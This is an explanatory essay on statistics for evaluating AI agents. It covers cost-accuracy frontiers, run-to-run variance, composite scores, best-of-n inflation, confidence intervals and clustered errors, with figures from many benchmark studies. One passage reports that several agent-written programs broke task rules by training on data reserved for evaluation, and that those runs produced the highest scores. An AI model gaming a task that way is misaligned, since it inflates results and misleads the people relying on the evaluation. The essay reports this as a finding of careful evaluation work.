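Kapoor and colleagues made the case for this kind of chart in 2024 with 13 programming agents on HumanEval. They ran each agent five times on all 164 problems. Seven of the results, from models that are now long out of date, show what a frontier can reveal:

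| Agent | Average solved | Lowest and highest run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

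Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails its example tests. Warming simply makes up to five attempts with increasing randomness. LDB debugs its own code, and LATS explores alternative solutions. Only the first six of the 13 agents in the table have no rival that is both cheaper and more accurate. LATS is among the other seven. A table of success rates alone would have shown LATS slightly behind plain GPT-4, but not that it cost 70 times as much.

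In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues drew the same chart for each of nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model tested was on it in only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini with low reasoning effort were each on it in four. Gemini was on the frontier so often partly because it costs only $0.10 per million input tokens, and no other agent can beat the cheapest one on cost.

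The charts also show how much small gains cost. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On Online Mind2Web, two pairings of model and harness had success rates only two points apart, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Some points on the charts may be in the wrong place because Liu found double counting in HAL's cost records.

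### What the frontier leaves open

The frontier ranks only some pairs of agents. A and B are both on it, so a buyer choosing between them still has to decide how much a success is worth. More agents tend to be on the frontier when their prices differ more. Six of the 13 HumanEval agents were on it, at costs from five cents to over six dollars.

Chance can also decide which agents are on the frontier. LDB with GPT-4 is there only because it solved 0.1 percentage points more than warming, or about a sixth of one problem, at 2.6 times the cost. The two agents' scores across runs overlap almost completely, so another five runs could easily reverse their order and remove LDB from the frontier. These agents had five runs each, but most of HAL's results come from a single run because repeating them would have cost too much.

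An agent's cost varies from run to run, as does its success. Qian and colleagues ran one agent six times on each of 20 ClawMark tasks. Within a task, the standard deviation averaged 19% of the mean for quality and 26% for cost. To account for this variation, their method randomly reweights the recorded runs many times, recalculating average quality and cost each time. It keeps a new harness only if a large enough share of the recalculations show an improvement. An evaluator could use the same technique to report how often each agent lands on the frontier, which would be more informative than a line through the averages.

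HAL's frontier also assumes that a user can send each task to one of two agents at random, so its line is the convex hull, with straight segments between agents. Kapoor and colleagues drew the HumanEval frontier the same way and left out plain GPT-4 for this reason. Someone who sent 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would spend the same $1.93 as GPT-4 and solve about 91.2% on average, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%.

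That is reasonable for a company with thousands of similar tasks, though the company has to maintain two agents. It suits someone with a single task less well, because that person gets the result of one agent or the other, not the average.

Even without mixing agents, the hull is justified because an agent below it is never the best choice for a buyer with a fixed V. On HumanEval, plain GPT-4 has a higher net value than escalation only if a solved problem is worth more than about 22 cents, and at that price warming already has a higher net value than either. The slope between neighbouring agents on the hull gives the break-even price, which is $4.75 per success between A and B.

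However, a buyer who has a firm limit of $2.00 for all 164 problems and wants to use one agent throughout should choose plain GPT-4, even though it lies below the line. A chart that also plots the agents off the line is useful to both kinds of buyer.

### Success first, efficiency second

Evaluators can also rank agents by success and report efficiency separately. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for 100 household activities in a simulator, such as cleaning and preparing food. Its primary measure is the largest share of goal conditions the agent has met at any one time. Six secondary measures cover time, the distance the robot travels, the movement of each hand while it handles objects, and two kinds of disturbance to the home. Evaluators can report these in ordinary units or relative to the results of people who did the same activities in virtual reality.

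This order makes sense when agents rarely succeed. On the 12 simplest activities, the first agent tested met none of the goal conditions under the full rules, so there was no point in comparing its efficiency with anyone else's. Separate measures also suit side effects with no obvious price, such as moving someone's belongings around.

As a strict ranking rule, however, "success first" puts any gain in success above any saving in cost. A would beat B even if A cost a thousand times as much. Efficiency could matter only in exact ties, which are rare on a large benchmark. LDB with GPT-4 would rank above warming because of its lead of a sixth of a problem.

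An evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum success rate and ranking the agents that reach it from cheapest to most expensive. This is one of the options Qian and colleagues describe. With a minimum of 92% on HumanEval, warming comes first. With a minimum of 90%, LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes first, at $2.19. Plain GPT-4 misses the 90% minimum by 0.4 points, and slightly luckier runs would have put it first.

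### Leaderboards in late 2026

Current leaderboards often combine these approaches. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which averages results from nine evaluations, several of them agent tasks. The index excludes cost, but a separate chart plots it against average cost per task and draws a Pareto line. Other charts show output tokens and minutes per task. Each level of reasoning effort has its own entry, so buyers can see how much extra reasoning costs. Because the levels are listed separately, Claude Fable 5.2 holds three of the top four places, with GPT-6.2 Astra in third. The fastest entry, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, takes half a minute per task.

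The chart also marks a "most attractive quadrant" of high scores and low costs. By setting its edges, the site in effect chooses a minimum score and a maximum cost for its readers. The site also chose the scale of the cost axis. In the version Willison (2026) described in August, the axis was logarithmic and ran from $0.02 to $3. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, so the gap between $0.03 and $0.30 looks as wide as the gap between $0.30 and $3.00, although the first is a difference of 27 cents per task and the second $2.70.

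Artificial Analysis lists two models, K2 Horizon and MiniCPM5, at $0.00. A logarithmic axis cannot show a cost of zero. Taken literally, that price would also make their cost per success zero, so both models would rank first on that measure however few tasks they solved.

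## How the score varies from run to run

An agent's success and cost both change when it attempts the same tasks again, but every formula so far treats them as fixed. In the HumanEval comparison, LATS's success rate varied by about nine points over five runs. Researchers call this variation "seed variance", after the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator.

### Where the variation comes from

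A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so two runs from the same starting point should in theory be identical.

In practice, repeated runs often differ because of how providers serve models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum. A server can change that order when it groups several users' requests into a batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) also lists quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, and load balancing, which spreads requests over different machines. A provider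 may also update a model without changing its name.

The environment can also add variation. A web page may load late, a simulated customer may phrase an answer differently, or a robot's wheels may slip. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this because its games are deterministic, as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) notes. The same moves always have the same result, so any difference between two runs must come from the agent or the servers running it.

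A trained agent's score also varies with the training seed, which typically sets the model's starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), researchers retrained two robot-control models from scratch with five seeds each. The average success rates were 79.0% and 77.9%, with standard deviations (the typical distance of a result from the average) of 1.2 and 1.5 points. The two models' ranges overlapped, but the first led on every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Rerunning a single trained copy cannot measure this variation, because each seed produces a different agent.

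### How much success rates move

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in real software. The study paired three models with two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations through all 500 tasks ten times. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

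Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any pairing of model and harness, and sometimes increased it. With the simpler harness, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.7 points at the model's usual temperature to 1.2 at temperature 0. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, had the same spread as before but solved 20.4% of tasks instead of 31.4%.

Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference typically came at the fifth token at normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to extend part of Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, until one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place,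 while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The success rate varies between runs only if the agent solves some tasks in some runs but not in others. The share of such tasks differs so much between agents that one agent's consistency is little guide to another's. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so its results varied on more than a third of the tasks. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, at low reasoning effort, fully solved 42 of 50 computer tasks in all five runs and six in none, so only two varied. In the data-processing study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2.

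### How much cost moves

Costs vary a lot from run to run, even when success doesn't. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models four times on every SWE-bench Verified task. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code ten times on each version of 33 programming tasks. The run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest, and on one task the range was 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Tidier code reduced token use by about 7%, but to detect this they had to pool hundreds of runs and discard the roughly 10% that were furthest from their task's median.

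In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 15 times on each of 180 combinations of task, instructions and reasoning effort. Costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount for their combination. The spread in dollars was roughly proportional to the combination's cost.

These three results are more consistent than they look, because the gap between the cheapest and most expensive run grows with the number of runs. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Smékal's factor of 1.34 implies that the most expensive run typically costs 1.8 times as much as the cheapest among four runs and 2.5 times as much among ten, which is close to what the other two studies found.

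The extra spending seems to improve accuracy only a little. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent was more likely to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

### The variance of success times efficiency

A score such as SPL combines both kinds of variation. Let the score of one run be X = S × E, where S is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. On successful runs, the efficiency ratio E has mean m and variance s² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Then:

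average of X = p × m

average of X² = p × (m² + s²)

The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

variance of X = p(m² + s²) − p²m² = p(1 − p)m² + ps²

The first term comes from the chance of failing and the second from uneven efficiency among the successes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its successful runs have ratios of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often, so that p = 0.5, m = 0.6 and s = 0.2. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, and the standard deviation is 0.33.

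The success of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the composite may look steadier. But its mean is also lower, 0.30 instead of 0.50. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean allows a fair comparison:

(standard deviation ÷ mean)² = (1 − p) ÷ p + s² ÷ (pm²)

The first term on the right is the value for the success rate alone, and the second can't be negative, so relative to its mean, the composite always varies at least as much as the success rate. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.11 times the mean for the composite and 1.00 times for success.

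The difference is larger for agents that rarely fail. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its number of actions varies by Smékal's factor of 1.34. The score's standard deviation is then 23% of its mean if the score measures success alone, 38% if it multiplies success by efficiency, and 70% if it squares the efficiency ratio without a cap.

Two agents with the same score can also differ in how much their scores vary from run to run. Agents A and B, for example, both scored 0.40 on SPL. Suppose A has an 80% chance of solving any task and B a 40% chance, with their ratios fixed at 0.5 and 1. Over five tasks, the standard deviation of SPL is then 0.09 for A and 0.22 for B. If both agents attempted the tasks again, their scores would probably differ.

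Batra and colleagues made a similar argument about SPL in 2020. They imagined a robot that takes nearly the same path every time but, because its movements are slightly noisy, sometimes stops just inside the success zone and sometimes just outside it. Its SPL therefore jumps between almost its full value and zero. They give the variance of average SPL as p(1 − p) times the square of the average SPL over N episodes.

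That formula should be divided by N. Without the division, testing more episodes would not reduce the variance, yet the paper recommends large test sets for that purpose. The formula also squares the average SPL, which already includes the failures, when it should square the efficiency ratio. If that ratio is a constant m, the variance of the average is p(1 − p)m² ÷ N. For p = 0.5, m = 0.6 and 100 episodes, the standard deviation is 0.03, whereas the printed formula gives 0.15 for any number of episodes. Batra and colleagues' point about the single run is still correct.

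### How many runs a comparison needs

A common approximation gives the number of runs each agent needs for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the typical standard deviation of a round was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point gain therefore takes about nine rounds per agent, and a one-point gain takes 36. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single round.

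The same formula shows how many more runs a composite score can require. Suppose one agent succeeds 50% of the time and another 70%, and both have the efficiency of the earlier example (m = 0.6, s = 0.2). Telling them apart takes about 92 runs per agent using success rate and about 119 using success times efficiency. Because the two agents are equally efficient, the efficiency term adds only noise to the comparison.

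When agents differ mainly in efficiency, the composite separates them better than success rate does. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time, but one has an average ratio of 0.5 and the other 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. No number of runs would separate them by success rate, but about 11 runs each would separate them by composite score. Comparing the ratios of successful runs directly would take even fewer.

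In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of harness and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The highest and lowest of the six average scores differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a pairing, 0.0107. When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using only three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

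A planned switch to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, and the full set of runs left no reasonable doubt that the increase was real. Someone who ran each model only once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. These figures come from a single task, and a score averaged over many tasks varies less.

### Squared ratios and caps

RHAE, ARC Prize's score for ARC-AGI-3, squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so the average of several runs' scores differs from the score for their average action count. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an agent takes 10 in one run and 100 in the next. The runs score 100% and 1%, which average 50.5%. But the agent's average count is 55 actions, which would score (10 ÷ 55)² = 3.3%. An agent that scored 50.5% on every run would take about 14 actions.

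Among runs slower than the baseline, variation raises the average score, because each action saved adds more to the score than the one before. Runs of 20 and 40 actions average 15.6%, while a steady 30 actions scores 11.1%. Around the baseline, variation lowers the average, because the cap limits the credit for fast runs. An agent that alternates between 5 and 15 actions averages 10, the baseline. With the 100% cap used at launch, its level scores are 100% and 44%, for an average of 72%. The current cap of 115% raises that average to 80%, which is still below the 100% scored by an agent that takes 10 actions every time.

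An agent can take fewer actions overall and still score lower. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels at two settings of reasoning effort. At the higher setting it took fewer actions (7,758 versus 8,347) but scored slightly lower (98.77 versus 98.97). Cutting more actions on levels already well below the baseline adds little or nothing to the score, and a few slow levels are enough to lower it. The agent ran only one round at each setting, so the 0.2-point difference could also be due to chance.

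The fixed order of the levels makes scores on single games more variable, because an agent that gets stuck also misses every later level. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, an agent using GPT-5.5 completed only the first of six levels of the game r11l and scored 4.76. The same agent design scored between 47.62 and 100 on that game with weaker models or less reasoning.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran one unchanged agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness the model had written itself, through ten rounds of 20 public games. Its score ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a mean of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99. The median standard deviation for individual games was 18.78 points, and for one game it was over 30. If games vary independently, averaging over 20 of them reduces a standard deviation of 18.78 to about 4.2, close to the observed 3.99.

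The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the 55 semi-private games. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about 18 points lower with low reasoning effort than with none. If Astra's scores vary about as much as those of Lehmann and Vahdati's agent, that gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

Scores near the maximum have little room to vary. *VISTA* (2026), a system that also used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 99.00, 98.90 and 99.23 in three rounds, a standard deviation of 0.17. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same margin of error to every leaderboard entry.

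### Dividing by a handful of successes

Cost-of-pass divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate, so an agent that never succeeds in the test gets an infinite value. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, which makes the true cost-of-pass $3.33. Five runs can give the following estimates:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Estimated cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|
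| 0 | 17% | infinite |
| 1 | 36% | $5.00 |
| 2 | 31% | $2.50 |
| 3 or more | 16% | $1.67 or less |

Every possible result differs from the true value by more than 80 cents, and the average result is infinite because one of them is infinite. It takes 13 runs to bring the chance of an infinite estimate below 1%. For a task the agent solves one time in ten, that chance is still 12% after 20 runs.

Dropping the tasks with no successes would make the agent look cheaper than it is, because these are mostly the hard ones. Reporting the success rate and the cost per attempt separately keeps both figures finite, and readers can still divide the cost by the success rate after pooling enough runs.

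### Reporting the best run

An evaluator who runs an agent several times and publishes the highest score overstates what the agent normally does. The overstatement grows with the number of tries and with the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly did in 11 of Bjarnason and colleagues' 12 combinations, the best round exceeds the true average by these amounts:

| Rounds | In standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 1.5 points | If it is 4 points |
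|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 6.2 |

Bjarnason and colleagues' success rates typically have a spread of 1.5 points, and Lehmann and Vahdati found a spread of about 4 points for RHAE. An agent's RHAE could therefore rise by six points without the agent improving, just because someone ran it ten times.

Choosing the best run separately for each task inflates the score much more than choosing the best full round. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, and its best full round out of ten was 37.0%, but counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded gives 52.9%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks in real business software, such as accounting and project management systems. For four models, keeping the best of three runs on each task raised the average score by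 roughly eight points over a single run. That score gives partial credit, and even the best model completed fewer than 4% of the tasks in full.

This kind of selection raises a composite score in two ways, because the best run is more likely both to succeed and to be efficient. The agent in the variance example has an average composite of 0.30. With the best of three runs per task, its success rate rises from 50% to 87.5% and its composite nearly doubles, to 0.58. The 0.58 includes the resources used by only one of the three runs. If failed runs use at least as many resources as the most efficient successful runs, the composite would be 0.23 or less when all three runs are counted.

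Reporting the best of several settings inflates a score in the same way as reporting the best of several runs. Even if six levels of reasoning effort made no difference, the highest of the six scores would be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the setting and reporting its score from another set. Lehmann and Vahdati chose the agent for their repeated test after seeing the results for all 27 harnesses. It originally scored 53.56 and averaged 47.97 over the nine new rounds.

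They also compared two ways of choosing among three versions of each harness. Picking the version with the best score on the 20 test games gave an average of 30.66 on those games, while picking by the score on five separate games gave 29.06. Some of the difference is probably luck, because each version had only one round, though part of it may reflect better choices.

Evaluators can also select runs without meaning to. Runs on hard tasks take longer, so a server crash is more likely to interrupt them. If an evaluator replaces only the interrupted runs, the replacements will tend to go better than the runs they replace. The study of executable world models and verification therefore repeated all 25 games whenever a run failed beyond recovery. That happened once, when a machine restarted. In the discarded round, the agent had taken 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61.

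Someone who wants a finished product has good reason to keep the best of several attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best flight-delay program using one set of flights and scored it on another. The median score rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. The gain is real because the user keeps the program and doesn't need the agent to succeed again, but the user pays for every attempt.

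Before choosing, they rejected any program that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and barely changed the spread between the averages.

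## What a small number of tasks does to the score

An agent that averages 60% on 25 tasks might average 70% on 25 others of the same kind. Rerunning it on the first 25 would give a better estimate of its average on those tasks but would not reveal this difference. Learning how the agent would do on similar tasks requires testing it on more of them.

A firm that wants to automate 25 recurring jobs, and has tested an agent on all of them, needs only an estimate of how well the agent does those jobs. Most readers of a benchmark want to use the agent for work that the benchmark doesn't contain, so they need an estimate of how well it would do on new tasks.

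### Variance between and within tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger collection that nobody sees. The average score then has two sources of error. Between-task variance measures how much the agent's long-run average differs from one task to the next. Within-task variance measures how much its runs at the same task differ. With N tasks:

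squared standard error = between-task variance ÷ N + within-task variance ÷ (N × runs per task)

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. The 95% margin is about twice as large, in each direction. Suppose that a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.06 between tasks and 0.05 within them:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | 95% margin |
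|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 6.6 points | ±13 points |
| 25 | 10 | 5.1 points | ±10 points |
| 25 | unlimited | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| 55 | 1 | 4.5 points | ±9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 points | ±6.5 points |
| 250 | 1 | 2.1 points | ±4.1 points |

Running 25 tasks ten times each takes 250 runs but leaves a larger error in the score than running 100 tasks once each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends more tasks with fewer attempts at each. Writing a new task often costs more than rerunning an old one, so an evaluator may have to settle for extra runs of existing tasks.

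Some repetition is still necessary, because single runs can't separate the two variances. Averaging the variance among runs of each task gives the within-task variance. The variance of the task averages equals the between-task variance plus the within-task variance divided by the number of runs. In the example, ten runs per task would give 0.06 + 0.05/10 = 0.065, and subtracting 0.005 leaves the between-task variance of 0.06.

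How much reruns help depends on how the variance within tasks compares with the variance between tasks. In one of Miller's examples, tasks are pass or fail and their probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the within-task variance is twice the between-task variance. Running each task a second time cuts the squared standard error by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

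Setting a model's temperature to 0 does not remove this limit. At temperature 0, a model always gets right a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In the same example, the within-task variance disappears but the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single round stays the same, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

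These margins are wide compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. For any score between 0 and 1, the total variance is at most the average times 1 minus the average. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games could therefore have a margin of up to 13 points as an estimate for other games of the same kind. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, which may not be enough to show that it would also lead on 55 new games. (Both models played the same games, so the comparison is probably more precise than their separate margins suggest.)

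The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which benchmark designers rarely do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) describes benchmark tasks as a convenience sample. If designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, adding more tasks chosen this way shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged.

### The leverage of one task

With 25 equally weighted tasks, a single success or failure moves the score by 4 points. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, compares versions of the agent on the ten public games that take people the most actions. One game could move the average score across those ten by 10 points.

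Weights increase the leverage of some tasks. If 25 tasks have weights from 1 to 25, the heaviest is worth 7.7 points and the lightest 0.3. The weighted average is also less precise. If all the tasks vary equally, its standard error is that of an unweighted average over a smaller number of tasks:

effective number of tasks = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Here that is 325² ÷ 5,525, or about 19.

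One task can influence an uncapped score, such as WES, even more. In an average over 25 tasks, one task done in a tenth of the human steps adds 40 points before any penalty for failures. Ten tasks done in exactly the human number of steps would together add the same amount.

A single task can decide a ranking when there are few tasks. Agents A and B tied at 0.40 on SPL over five tasks. If the evaluator had left out task 1, which both solved, A would have scored 0.375 and B 0.25. Without task 3, which only A solved, A would have scored 0.375 and B 0.50. Without task 5, which neither solved, both would have scored 0.50.

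### Groups of related tasks

The 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games contain 183 levels, but N in the formula is 25 because the benchmark score is an average over games. Results from levels in the same game aren't independent, because those levels share the same mechanics and come in a fixed order. Using 183 for N could understate the standard error by a factor of up to 2.7.

Where an evaluator averages over individual questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary squared standard error of n results and adds a term for results from the same group:

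added term = (1 ÷ n²) × sum over pairs in the same group of [(first result − average) × (second result − average)]

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose an agent attempts ten games with five levels each, and completes every level in six games and none in the other four. The 50 results average 60%, with an ordinary standard error of 6.9 points. The clustered standard error is 15.5 points, the same as for ten independent results. In evaluations of Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, but raised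 it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many variants of a school maths problem. One small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the approximate increase in variance:

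variance multiplier = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation within a template

The correlation was about 0.74, so the multiplier for ten variants is 7.7, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Related agent tasks can be much less alike. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu found that differences between repositories typically explained only about 3% of the variance in an agent's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories estimated an agent's score only about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random from the full set.

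Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried estimating the margin of error by resampling whole groups from the evaluated set. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. With one repository they never did, because a single group contains no information about differences between groups.

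An evaluator can take that information from earlier results on the same benchmark. Qiu used the correlation from ten other submissions to widen the ordinary intervals on SWE-bench, and the widened intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time. The method failed when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, intervals for that score contained the true value as little as 76% of the time. The method therefore needs testing before anyone applies it to a composite score.

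### Margins on small sets

The usual 95% margin assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large sets. On small ones it can give impossible results, as with these outcomes on 25 pass-or-fail tasks, each attempted once:

| Tasks solved | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41% to 79% | 41% to 77% |
| 24 | 88% to 104% | 80% to 99% |
| 25 | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |

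When an agent solves all 25 tasks, its results show no variation, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including the true success rates that are compatible with the result. An agent with a true rate of 90% would solve all 25 tasks about 7% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out 90%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve for large samples. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The Wilson interval came close to its stated coverage at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the results.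 For 25 successes out of 25, the Bayesian interval runs from 87% to 99.9%.

The simulated data suited the Bayesian method because they came from the same distribution of success rates that it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the usual formula. Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, but few agent benchmarks have that many.

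The Wilson interval applies only to independent successes and failures. Ten runs at each of 25 tasks are not 250 independent results, and SPL and RHAE are not pass-or-fail scores, so evaluators often use the bootstrap instead. It draws 25 tasks from the original 25, with repeats allowed, then draws runs from those available for each chosen task and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The same procedure works for ratios such as cost per success.

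The bootstrap can reuse only the tasks that the evaluator has. Suppose one task in 20 would trap an agent in a long and expensive loop. A random set of 25 tasks contains no such task 28% of the time. Resampling can't add one, so the interval for cost would then be too low and too narrow. An agent that solves all 25 tasks in every run also gets a bootstrap interval of 100% to 100%, the same error as with the usual formula. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small sets, both for success rates and for a score that is not a simple average.

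### The Atari case study

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the standard treatment of these problems in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Its main case is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that limits training to two to three hours of play per game. Researchers rescale the score on each game so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average person. Most published results came from three or five training runs, and researchers usually compared median scores across the games without giving a margin of error.

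Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were unreliable. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER might be better.

A third algorithm, CURL, had also appeared to beat DER, but its published result used the maximum score over several evaluations instead of the usual score at the end of training. With CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published figures, and it also beat CURL with the usual procedure.

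The median was also biased with few runs. The expected median for the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought would be enough. Even with 100 runs on each side, a comparison of SPR with itself could show a difference of 20%.

Since few laboratories can do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Every resample includes all 26 games, so the intervals show how much the result might change if someone trained the algorithms again, but not how much it might change with 26 other games.

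### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean and median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it drops the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and averages the middle 130. A few extreme scores can't dominate it as they can a mean. It also uses more of the data than a median, so it needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

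Figures from Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the choice matters. They list the average score of four agents from 2022 and 2023 on each of the 26 games. Summarising those 26 figures in different ways gives:

| Aggregate | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 |
| Mean without Boxing and Krull | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.67 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.65 |

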